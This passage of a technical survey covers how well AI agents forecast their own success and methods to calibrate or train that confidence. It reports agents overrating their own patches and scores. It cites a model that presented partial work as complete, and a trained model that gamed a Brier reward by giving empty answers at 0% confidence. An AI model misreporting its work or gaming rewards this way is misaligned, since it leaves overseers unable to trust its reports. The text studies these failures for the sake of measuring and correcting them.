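Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The share of failed patches given a 70% or higher chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. In one task, a book catalog had to return a new identifier. The ordinary reviewer approved a one-line patch that later failed, giving it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further, found that a later function would drop the new field, and gave the patch a 25% chance. Bug-hunting reviews cost $0.52 each, compared with $0.23 for ordinary reviews.

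An instruction like this can improve calibration in two ways. The reviewer may find real faults and lower its confidence in the patches that have them, or it may lower its confidence in every patch, which also helps when most patches fail. Kaddour and colleagues separated the two effects by measuring how far confidence fell for patches that worked and for those that didn't.

| Model | Fall for working patches | Fall for failed patches |
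|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

GPT became generally less confident. Gemini and Claude seem to have found some real faults, but neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

If gloom is all that an instruction adds, arithmetic can supply it for free. Kaddour and colleagues took GPT's ordinary reviews and applied Platt scaling, which passes each confidence figure x through a fitted curve,

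corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(ax + b)).

This correction lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, well below the 0.30 obtained by looking for bugs. AUROC stayed at 0.58 because a curve that always rises keeps the patches in the same order. The corrected figures no longer mislead an engineer about how likely the average patch is to work, but they don't help her choose which patches to read any better than the original figures did.

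The ECE of 0.01 needs some caution because it most likely comes from fitting and scoring the curve on the same tasks. The paper describes no separate set of tasks for checking the curve. With discrimination this weak, the fitted curve must be nearly flat, so most corrected figures end up close to 35%. This kind of fit makes the average corrected figure match the success rate on the tasks used for fitting, which brings ECE near zero almost automatically. If the researchers had fitted the curve on 50 tasks and checked it on the other 50, chance differences in success rate between the two halves would alone have produced an average error of about 0.08.

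### Could faulty tests explain the gap?

All of these results rely on the tests to determine whether a patch is correct, but OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. In the best case for the agents, 30 of the 100 sampled tasks were broken and all 30 patches were correct but counted as failures, which would add 30 percentage points to each success rate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
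|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| If agents did as well on broken tasks as on sound ones | 50% | 31% | 39% |
| If every patch for a broken task was correct | 65% | 52% | 57% |
| Mean confidence after the run | 73% | 77% | 61% |

Even then, the reviewers were overconfident by 8, 25 and 4 points. The second row is more realistic. It still assumes that the broken tasks rejected every patch, so all 35 of GPT's successes came from the 70 sound tasks, a success rate of 50%. If GPT's patches for the broken tasks were equally good, its true overall rate was also 50%, and its reviewers were overconfident by 23 points. The gap would be 46 points for Gemini and 22 for Claude.

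The smallest possible gap between each agent's confidence and its success rate depends on how many broken tasks the sample contained. A random sample of 100 from the 731 public tasks would usually include between 22 and 38. Under the most generous assumption, the upper limit on Claude's success rate would reach its mean confidence of 61% with 34 broken tasks, and GPT's would reach its own mean confidence with 38. Only Gemini would still be overconfident at every count in that range. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which reports an audit of the whole set, gives a lower estimate of 15–24% unsolvable tasks. At 24%, the upper limits would be 59% for GPT, 46% for Gemini and 51% for Claude.

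The calculation also assumes that every recorded success was real. Any false successes would make the true rates lower and the overconfidence greater.

However, faulty tests could in principle account for all of the overconfidence that remained when agents looked for bugs. Those agents' average confidence was 61% for GPT and 47% for Claude, both below the most generous success rates.

Wrong labels also lower the measured AUROC, but GPT's reviewers would still be poor at telling good patches from bad after correcting for this. If they were as confident about wrongly rejected patches as about accepted ones, the measured AUROC of 0.58 would correspond to a true value of about 0.60 in the realistic case and 0.65 in the most generous one.

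### Predictions before an attempt

Coding agents on one benchmark are a narrow basis for a general claim, but there is also an earlier study by Barkan and colleagues. They asked models from three families (Llama, GPT and Claude) to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. All the models were overconfident. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose. Their AUROC, which measures how well predictions separate successes from failures, seemed to improve too, though for most Claude models it was still lower than for several of the Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better judge of its own chances.

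The researchers then tested whether the models became more cautious after failing. Each model was offered nine work contracts in a row. Each contract paid $1 for correct code and charged $1 for incorrect code. The model had to state its chance of success and accept or decline. It learned the result after each contract it accepted, and could see everything so far when making the next decision. The researchers chose the tasks so that each had a 50% chance of being one the model could solve, and they repeated the experiment with 512 sequences.

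After eight contracts, every model still predicted a success rate above 50%. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions or decisions, and its profit stayed around zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its predictions only slightly but became much choosier. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half, as a perfect forecaster would, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, but it could already rank the tasks to some extent, and it made money once it declined the ones it ranked near the bottom.

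A risk-neutral agent should accept any contract with a chance of success above 50%. Sonnet 3.5 used a higher threshold, which partly made up for its inflated estimates. The models' decisions generally followed their stated probabilities closely, which Barkan and colleagues take as evidence that models report their confidence reliably. But the prompt asked for the probability and then the decision on the same line, so a model may have made its decision agree with the number it had just written.

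The tasks in this experiment were also unusually easy to tell apart. To get the 50% chance, the researchers combined 271 tasks that every model had solved with 193 that every model had failed. This left out the borderline tasks, which are hardest to forecast.

The third experiment used 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls each. Ten models reported their confidence after every call and again after submitting their work. All were overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest, became much less overconfident as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, unlike the agents that assessed Claude Opus 4.5's partial runs for Kaddour and colleagues. The two experiments used different models, and only Barkan's had agents judge their own work as they did it.

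The Sonnet models' AUROC rose during the first steps and later fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first helped distinguish those tasks from the ones they would fail. Confidence on the failed tasks rose more slowly but eventually reached a similar level. For four of the ten models, all four from OpenAI, confidence after submission distinguished successes from failures significantly better than confidence at the first step. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

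### Hard questions and easy ones

The coding agents succeeded on 22–35% of their tasks, so those tests were hard for them. The difficulty matters because both people and language models tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

Hard and easy questions are difficult to compare fairly because a set of harder questions usually differs in other ways too. Michael and colleagues avoided this problem with a test called LifeEval. The test gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is right to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Widening the margin makes the question easier without changing anything else.

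No one has to wait for anybody to die, because the true probability comes from U.S. life tables. For a guess of k years and a margin of r years, it is

p = Σ Sᵢqᵢ, for every age i from k − r to k + r,

where Sᵢ is the chance of living to age i and qᵢ is the chance that someone of that age dies before the next birthday. An evaluator can therefore check a single answer exactly, without replays.

The models' average confidence rose with the margin, but by less than the true probability did. With the one-year margin, their average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With the 20-year margin, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

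The chat models guessed the age almost as well as the reasoning models. On average, their guesses had a 52.8% chance of being close enough, compared with 54.2% for the reasoning models and 56.8% for the best possible guesses. But the chat models' confidence averaged 66.5%, compared with 53.5% for the reasoning models. Michael and colleagues also measured how quickly overconfidence grew with difficulty. On their scale, a model should score about 1 if its confidence doesn't change with difficulty and 0 if its confidence fully adjusts. The chat models averaged 0.73 and the reasoning models 0.17. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, which means its confidence hardly changed with the margin.

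Even a sensible forecaster would show some of this pattern. If an agent can't tell hard tasks from easy ones, its best strategy is to report the same middling confidence for all of them, which will make it look overconfident on the hard ones and underconfident on the easy ones. This explanation doesn't apply to LifeEval, because its questions state the margin, but it could apply to coding agents, which have to work out how hard a bug will be.

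Difficulty does not fully explain the overconfidence, since the models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy across all the question sets. One set asked them to judge supplied answers, half of which were deliberately false. The models overestimated how likely these answers were to be correct, much as the coding agents did when they reviewed finished patches. However, LifeEval and the other sets test single answers, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

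Forecasts that hardly vary can look accurate or far off depending on the agent's results. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long they would take, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both predicted roughly an hour and a half for most programming tasks. Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, so its forecasts looked quite good overall, but GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes, and its forecasts were about four times too long.

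### Measurements on newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks has risen to about 80%, so an agent that matched it and still predicted 73% would be slightly underconfident. Kaddour and colleagues measured the gaps of 34 to 55 points on three earlier models, and those gaps may not hold for their successors.

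System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, provide some indirect evidence. Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer that it was unsure of. Opus 5 also made up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, although it was more accurate overall. *GPT 5.5*, a commentary by thezvi on OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, reports that the model gave overconfident answers more often than before but was much less likely to present partial work as complete. These findings concern how firmly a model words its answers, which may not match the number it gives when asked for its chance of success.

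In the preliminary studies for *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave agents a compiled program and its documentation and had them write a new version from scratch, without internet access. The agents then estimated their own score on hidden tests. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 percentage points on average. They often answered about 80 even when their actual scores were much lower, so their estimates correlated little with their results.

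GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, and on several runs gave itself a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50%. Opus 5 usually underrated itself by more than 10 points. It gave itself 86 for each of two programs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. The two newer models answered a differently worded question, and in a separate turn after the work was done, so the change from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 may not be entirely due to the model.

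Opus 5's modest self-ratings may also be due more to the tasks than to its judgment, since its 96.8% accuracy on them left it almost no room to overrate itself. On one of the hardest programs, the source code of the PHP language, both newer models detected that the work had gone badly but still rated themselves at about 70, when their actual scores were 7% and 14.5%.

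## Estimating and correcting confidence from recorded runs

An evaluator can gather evidence about a recorded run's outcome without asking the agent, including the probability the model assigned to each token it wrote, the number of steps the run took, and whether other attempts at the same task had the same outcome. With enough runs labeled as successes or failures, the evaluator can convert this evidence into a probability of success and use the same procedure to correct the agent's stated confidence.

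### Signals that need no statement from the agent

A language model writes one token at a time, and gives each candidate for the next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole text, but this shrinks as the text gets longer, so researchers use an average. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

arithmetic mean = (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n
geometric mean = (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

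If four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.40 and 0.97, their arithmetic mean is 0.84 and their geometric mean is 0.78. The geometric mean is lower because the one low probability affects it more.

Calibration also depends on which tokens are averaged. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested five open models on three sets of math problems. In all 15 combinations, the arithmetic mean over the whole solution had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than either kind of mean over the final answer alone. This fits Michael and colleagues' warning about reading the answer's probability after written reasoning. Small differences between right and wrong attempts add up over the whole solution. Even so, a token's probability measures how predictable the text was to the model, not whether the text is correct. On the hardest set, Llama-3.1-8B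 solved only 35% of the problems, and its mean over the whole solution had an ECE of 0.46.

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the candidates for the next token:

H = −Σ p ln p.

The entropy H is 0.69 if an agent gives two tools a 50% probability each, and 0.06 if it gives them 99% and 1%. Entropy is also high when the model is split between two phrasings that mean the same thing, so Lin and colleagues argue for measuring uncertainty over meanings instead of tokens.

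Both signals take almost no extra computation to obtain if the model's supplier releases them. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that OpenAI and DeepSeek offered token probabilities through their chat interfaces in 2025, while Zhang and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did not. Entropy also requires the probabilities of tokens that the model didn't choose. *EAGer* (2025) approximates it with little computation by using only the few most likely tokens and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1.

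An evaluator can estimate an agent's confidence from the agreement between repeated attempts, without access to the model's internals. For example, if the agent attempts a task five times and four attempts leave the database in the same final state, the raw confidence is 80%. This takes five runs instead of one, and outside a simulation, actions such as refunding a customer can't be repeated just to measure confidence. Results can also be hard to compare, since two different patches may fix the same bug. An agent that misreads an instruction the same way every time will get a confidence of 100% and fail every time. Most methods of this kind were built for single answers, as *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) points out, so their value for long runs is less certain.

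Run length can be read from any log. In some of the earlier experiments, the step number alone predicted success about as well as stated confidence did. Once a run has ended, its total length can also be used as evidence of whether it succeeded.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probability of each token written | Almost none |
| Entropy | Probabilities of the other likely tokens too | Almost none |
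| Agreement | Final results, and a task that is safe to repeat | A full run for each repeat |
| Run length | A log of the steps | None |

Another method requires access to the model itself. Ma and colleagues kept each solution fixed, switched off random parts of the network, and measured how much the probabilities of the answer changed. On the hardest problems, this gave Llama-3.1-8B an ECE of 0.15, compared with 0.62 for the average over its answer tokens. The method took about five extra passes through the model, and the researchers had to tune it separately for each model and problem set.

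### Fitting a correction

Recalibration starts with runs with known outcomes. The evaluator divides them at random into a fitting set and a test set, keeping all attempts at the same task together so that the test uses only new tasks. The evaluator then chooses a type of curve, fits it to map confidence to outcomes in the fitting set, applies it unchanged to the test set, and scores the result. If runs are scarce, cross-validation makes better use of them. The evaluator splits the runs into five groups, fits the curve on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has served as the test set once.

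*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compares such methods under the assumption that the fitting and test data come from the same distribution. For an agent, this means that both sets of runs use the same model, tools and step limit, and a similar mix of tasks.

Platt scaling, named after its inventor, is the correction that Kaddour and colleagues applied to GPT's reviews. It has two adjustable numbers, a and b. The usual version first converts each confidence figure c to log odds, z = ln(c / (1 − c)), and then computes

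corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b)).

With a = 1 and b = 0, the reported figures don't change. A smaller a pulls them closer together, and a negative b lowers them all. The evaluator picks the a and b that give the best average log score on the fitting set. The agent in the earlier 20-task example succeeded 60% of the time when it reported 90%, and 30% of the time when it reported 60%. The best fit for those runs is a = 0.70 and b = −1.13, which corrects 90% to 60% and 60% to 30%. If the agent then reports 75% on a new task, the corrected figure is 41%.

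Temperature scaling fixes b at zero and adjusts a single number, the temperature T:

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).

A temperature of 2 turns 90% into 75%. Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling surprisingly effective for image and document classifiers, but it suits agents less well because, with only two outcomes, it can pull a figure toward 50% but never past it. No temperature will turn 60% into 30%, for example. The best temperature for the 20-task agent is about 9, which turns 90% into 56% and 60% into 51%, while the actual success rates were 60% and 30%.

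Isotonic regression corrects confidence without assuming a particular curve. It finds the corrected values with the smallest squared error on the fitting set, provided that a higher raw confidence never gets a lower corrected one. Suppose an agent reports 60%, 70% and 80% confidence on ten runs each, and succeeds in four, three and six of them. The success rate falls from 40% to 30% between the first two groups, so isotonic regression merges them and corrects both to their joint rate of 35%. Reports of 80% are corrected to 60%.

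Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive *a* are strictly increasing, so they change the probabilities but keep the runs in the same order, leaving AUROC unchanged. *Probability calibration*, a guide from the software library scikit-learn, explains that isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly because merging groups creates new ties.

If the fitted a is negative, the correction reverses the order of the confidence scores. Ma and colleagues got a = −0.30 when they recalibrated P(True), a model's estimate of the probability that its own answer is correct, for Qwen3-4B on one problem set. Answers with higher P(True) therefore received lower corrected confidence. Qwen3-4B had solved 94% of those problems, so the fitting set probably had too few failures to show whether success rose or fell with P(True).

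### How many labeled runs are enough

Ma and colleagues substantially reduced ECE on all three problem sets using fifty labeled examples. That is encouraging for agents, whose runs are expensive, but large errors are the easiest to reduce. If an agent succeeds in 35% of its runs, the success rate in a fitting set of 50 has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which carries over to the corrected figures. The standard error falls to about 3 points with 200 runs and 1.5 points with 1,000. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* gives the same rule for Platt scaling, where halving the remaining error takes four times as many samples.

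The number of failures also matters. Ma and colleagues needed fewer examples on the hardest problems, where overconfident mistakes were common. Fifty runs of an agent that succeeds 94% of the time contain about three failures, which is very little evidence about how often it fails when it is highly confident.

With a few hundred runs, Platt scaling is a safer choice than isotonic regression. According to scikit-learn's guide, isotonic regression does at least as well as Platt scaling once there are more than about 1,000 samples, but with fewer it is more likely to fit noise in the data. In the math results, isotonic regression was consistently better only against temperature scaling, which has a single adjustable number. That comparison used the average over answer tokens, and isotonic regression had a lower ECE in all 15 combinations. For P(True), where the researchers used Platt scaling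 with both a and b, isotonic regression did better in six comparisons, worse in eight and the same in one.

Even two adjustable numbers can fit a small sample too closely. If every success in the fitting set happens to have higher confidence than every failure, the log score keeps improving as a grows, and the corrected figures move toward 0% and 100%. Platt's remedy, which *Calibration Strategies for Robust Causal Estimation* (2025) describes, is to aim for slightly less extreme values:

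target for a success = (N₁ + 1) / (N₁ + 2)
target for a failure = 1 / (N₀ + 2),

where N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of successes and failures. With 18 successes and 32 failures, the targets are 0.95 and 0.03.

A correction fitted to one model can make another model's calibration much worse. When Ma and colleagues applied the correction fitted to Qwen3-4B to Llama-3.1-8B on the same problem set, ECE rose by 0.46 with isotonic regression and by 0.66 with temperature scaling. Applying a correction fitted on easy problems to hard ones reduced ECE, but the reverse usually increased it. A new model therefore needs new labeled runs, ideally on tasks about as hard as the ones it will face.

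### Holistic Trajectory Calibration

A single average can hide the step where a run went wrong. If average token confidence is 0.95 in each of ten steps and 0.40 in an eleventh, the mean over the steps is still 0.90. An evaluator could use the lowest step instead, which is one of the options in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026), but then low confidence in one search would count as much as low confidence in the final answer. Zhang and colleagues' method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), computes 48 such features in four groups and fits their weights to recorded outcomes.

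| Group | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 19 | Largest drop in average token probability between two steps |
| Position | 14 | Entropy and average probability in the first and the last step |
| Stability | 10 | Mean and variation of entropy over all steps |
| Structure | 5 | Number of steps, tokens per step |

Entropy here measures how evenly the confidence values are spread over the tokens of a step, not, as usual, over the candidates for one token. By the paper's definitions, four of the features duplicate others under different names, leaving 44 distinct quantities.

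A logistic model then combines the features x₁ to x₄₈ using fitted weights:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈)).

This is much like Platt scaling with 48 inputs. With 48 weights and at most 500 runs per benchmark, some features will seem to predict success by chance, so the fitting procedure also penalizes large weights (regularization). One version of the penalty shrinks all the weights, and another sets many of them to exactly zero. The second version kept about 5 features on the GAIA benchmark and 23 on GPQA, and it had a lower ECE and Brier score than the first on all eight benchmarks. Computing the features takes a few milliseconds per run, and fitting the model takes less than a second.

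The agents in the main experiments acted by writing Python code, which could call tools such as web search. Most benchmarks supplied 500 tasks, but GPQA had 448 and GAIA 165. These are the cross-validated results for the version with fewer features:

| Benchmark | Type of task | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.752 |
| HotpotQA | Questions needing several documents | 0.082 | 0.182 | 0.729 |
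| StrategyQA | Questions with implicit reasoning steps | 0.055 | 0.136 | 0.665 |
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 0.048 | 0.070 | 0.816 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 0.059 | 0.117 | 0.749 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Questions that challenge experts | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |
| GAIA | Assistant tasks with several tools | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |

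The largest improvement over stated confidence is on Humanity's Last Exam:

| | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.656 | 0.531 | 0.614 |
| HTC | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |

Nearly all of this gain came from correcting the scale of the confidence scores. The reliability term in Murphy's decomposition is at least the square of the ECE, so an ECE of 0.656 implies a reliability term of at least about 0.43. Perfectly recalibrating the stated confidence would have removed this term and lowered the Brier score from 0.531 to about 0.10 or less, without using token probabilities. HTC scored 0.090, so at most about 0.01 of its 0.44 improvement came from better distinguishing successful runs from failed ones.

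The agent can't have succeeded on many of these questions. A constant forecast of 10% gets a Brier score of 0.09 when about 10% of runs succeed, and HTC's discrimination is so weak that its score must be close to that of a constant forecast. If about 50 of the 500 runs succeeded, each AUROC has a standard error of around 0.04, so the rise from 0.614 to 0.644 may be due to chance. In one of the paper's examples, the agent had to calculate the frequency of the last note of a German folk song and got it wrong. The average token probability in its last step was 97%, and HTC gave the run 5%. That is much lower, but anyone who knew the success rate would have given a similar forecast for any question in the set.

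HTC also learns to predict the judging model's verdicts, including the wrong ones. If those errors moved the measured success rate closer to 50%, the agent's true success rate was below 10%.

On other benchmarks, HTC did distinguish successes from failures, most clearly in competition mathematics. To find out which features mattered, Zhang and colleagues pooled 3,446 runs from seven benchmarks. All 48 features together gave an AUROC of 0.843, and the five structural ones, which describe only the length of the run and its steps, gave 0.783. Differences in difficulty between the benchmarks probably inflate both figures, since the pooled 0.843 is higher than the AUROC on any single benchmark. Still, much of the information HTC uses is about length, which an evaluator can measure even when the supplier withholds token probabilities.

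### Moving the calibrator to other tasks

Zhang and colleagues also fitted HTC on one benchmark and applied it unchanged to another. Fitting on SimpleQA and applying the result to HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, worked slightly better than fitting on HotpotQA itself, with an ECE of 0.070 compared with 0.082. When they fitted HTC on MMLU-Pro and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam, it ranked runs as well as if it had been fitted on the exam itself (AUROC 0.645 compared with 0.644), but its probabilities were much less accurate (ECE 0.504 compared with 0.031). The weights came from questions that the agent usually answered correctly, and they gave far too much confidence on questions that it usually got wrong. In a case like this, fitting a Platt curve to a small set of labeled runs from the new benchmark would probably correct most of the error.

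For a harder test, the researchers fitted one calibrator, which they call the General Agent Calibrator, on seven benchmarks together and applied it to the eighth, GAIA, without using any GAIA outcomes.

| Method on GAIA | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability in the last step | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.607 |
| HTC fitted on GAIA | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |
| General Agent Calibrator | 0.118 | 0.245 | 0.647 |

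The general calibrator was much better than raw token probabilities and needed no labels from the new tasks. It also had the lowest ECE, but with only 165 tasks, the difference between 0.118 and 0.142 means little. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an expected ECE of about 0.08 on that many tasks if its reports were spread evenly over ten bins. HTC fitted on GAIA had a better Brier score and AUROC than the general calibrator, whose Brier score of 0.245 is barely below the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%. These results support a more modest conclusion than Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that the general calibrator could become a universal reliability layer for agents.

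GAIA is also the only one of the eight benchmarks designed for general assistants, with long plans, several tools, and real documents and websites. The other seven are question sets that the agents answered using tools, and none of the eight requires an agent to repair software or deal with a customer. The evidence for HTC is therefore weakest for long tasks in which the agent's actions change its environment. HTC also used the complete run in these experiments, and the most informative feature most often described the first or last step. Zhang and colleagues suggest fitting versions to unfinished runs to give an early warning, but they haven't developed them. For now, HTC can help someone decide whether to accept a finished result, but not whether to stop a run halfway.

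## Training agents to report calibrated confidence

Recalibration corrects an agent's confidence after the agent has reported it. Developers can also train the agent to report more accurate confidence, usually with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, and a program gives each attempt a number called a reward. Training then adjusts the model to make outputs with above-average rewards more likely.

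Training usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". The model therefore does best by always guessing, and a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. The model's stated confidence has no effect on the reward. According to *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), this kind of training makes models more overconfident.

A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, can make an agent's reward depend on its stated confidence. The agent states its probability of success, and after the run a program scores that probability against the outcome and includes the score in the reward. The expected Brier score is best when the stated probability equals the true chance of success, so an agent that says 90% but succeeds 60% of the time can increase its expected reward by reporting lower confidence.

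### A Brier reward for single answers

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to answer a question and state their confidence c in the answer. With y = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

reward = y − (c − y)².

At 90% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 10%, a correct answer earns 0.19 and a wrong one −0.01.

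The first term is necessary because a model can get a perfect Brier score by always answering wrongly and reporting 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues removed the term, a model they had already trained to answer well began to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Its accuracy fell to zero, and its Brier score was perfect.

With both terms in the reward, a model that has a chance p of being right and reports p has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the model gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and reporting the true chance that it is correct.

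The main experiment used a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and for two thirds of the questions the researchers had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. The model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of what might be wrong, and then gave its confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on six other question sets |
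|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The classifier is a second model of the same size that learned to predict whether the first model's answers were correct. It did almost as well as the Brier reward on HotpotQA, but on the other question sets its AUROC was only 0.58, compared with 0.68 for the Brier reward. Even the Brier reward left an average error of about 20 points on unfamiliar questions.

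Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Asking the conventionally trained model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier reward still had an ECE of 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip the analysis.

### Scoring every step against the final outcome

Hathidara applies the same idea to whole runs. The agent attempts each task six times and states its confidence c in the run's success at every step. Each step again takes the outcome Y of its attempt as its label and earns the reward

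r = w₁[1 − (c − Y)²] + w₂ · 4c(1 − c) + w₃e.

The first term is a Brier reward. The second, called the spread term, is highest at 50% confidence and zero at 0% and 100%, so it discourages extreme reports. The third is a small bonus for writing the confidence in the right format, where e is 1 if the agent does so and 0 otherwise. In the live experiments, the weights were 1, 0.1 and 0.2. The reward for a step with 60% confidence is therefore 0.84 + 0.096 + 0.2 = 1.136 if the attempt succeeds and 0.936 if it fails.

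The training procedure, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same task. It makes a step's output more likely or less likely according to

A = (Y − Ȳ) + (r − r̄),

where Ȳ is the share of the six attempts that succeeded and r̄ is their average step reward. If two of the six succeed, the first bracket is 2/3 for every step of a successful attempt and −1/3 for every step of a failed one. The agent thus learns to complete tasks and to forecast its success at the same time, and the forecasts need no labels beyond the outcomes that the training already produces.

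The spread term has a price, because the whole reward is no longer proper. With a true chance p and a spread weight w, the agent earns most by reporting

c = (p + 2w) / (1 + 4w).

At a weight of 0.1, an agent that is certain to fail should report 14%, and one that is certain to succeed should report 86%. Anyone who knows the weight can reverse the formula, but a user who takes the figures at face value will think that the first agent might succeed and the second might fail.

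### What the agents learned

Hathidara first trained the seven-billion-parameter agent on recordings of its own earlier runs. The agent received the beginning of a run and earned rewards for choosing the recorded action and for predicting the recorded outcome. As a check, a simple formula predicted success from only the step number and the length of the agent's output.

| Environment | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | Step number and output length only |
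|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

The simple formula did better than the trained agent in two of the three environments. The agent's confidence still contained some further information, since its AUROC was 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811 after a statistical adjustment removed the effects of step number and length.

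Part of the gain also came from the agent learning to report its confidence. Before training, it often left the number out, and each missing report counted as 50%. On the steps where it gave a number, its AUROC was already 0.610 in ALFWorld and 0.619 in TextWorld. The entropy of the untrained model's output had an AUROC of 0.741 in ALFWorld, higher than that of the trained agent's reported confidence.

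In WebShop, training with six confidence rewards led to similar AUROCs, between 0.820 and 0.882, while training without a confidence reward led to 0.559. One of the six was absolute error, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Its high AUROC doesn't make it a safe choice, because an agent can exaggerate every confidence report without changing its AUROC.

Hathidara then trained the agent as it played ALFWorld, using four versions of the reward. ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before (19–20%).

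Much of that fall came from learning the base rate. About 5% of the agent's reports came from successful runs, and its mean confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Always reporting the base rate would have given a Brier score of about 0.05, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054. In the first three steps, where the base rate is about 20%, they scored between 0.137 and 0.157. Always reporting that rate would have scored roughly 0.16, so the agents had learned slightly more than the base rate.

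The two versions with the spread term in the formula above had the highest ECEs, about 0.115. Successful runs produced 5% of the reports, so the formula predicts an average confidence of about 18%. The actual average for these versions was 16%, so the spread term may explain most of their remaining error. The other two versions instead rewarded distance from the group's average confidence and had ECEs of about 0.05.

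The agent mainly learned which tasks it fails. Before training, its confidence at the first step, when it had not yet seen the result of any action, barely predicted success (AUROC 0.56). Training raised the AUROC at that step to between 0.64 and 0.70. But the test chosen in advance was a different one, in which Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task over the first three steps. None of the four trained versions reliably improved on the untrained agent in that test.

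The training procedure helps to explain this. If all six attempts at a task fail, the reward (apart from the spread term) is higher the closer the reported confidence is to zero, so the agent learns to lower its confidence on tasks of that kind. It can learn what distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one only when a group of attempts includes both successes and failures. Hathidara chose 45 training tasks that the agent sometimes completed and sometimes failed, but even on these, all six attempts could end the same way.

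For models that answer after reasoning, *CALIBER* (2026) trains the confidence stated before reasoning to match the model's success rate on the question, and the confidence stated afterwards to match whether the particular answer is correct. Swapping these targets made calibration worse, especially on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

The evidence for live training is thin. Each version of the reward had only one training run, so some of the differences between versions could be due to chance. A model twice the size improved its AUROC from 0.697 to 0.729, but the interval for the change included zero. In TextWorld, the agent got better at distinguishing attempts at the same task early on, but Hathidara could not separate the effect of the confidence reward from that of writing the number more reliably. In WebShop, the agent completed under 2% of tasks, too few to judge.

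### Search tools and code tools

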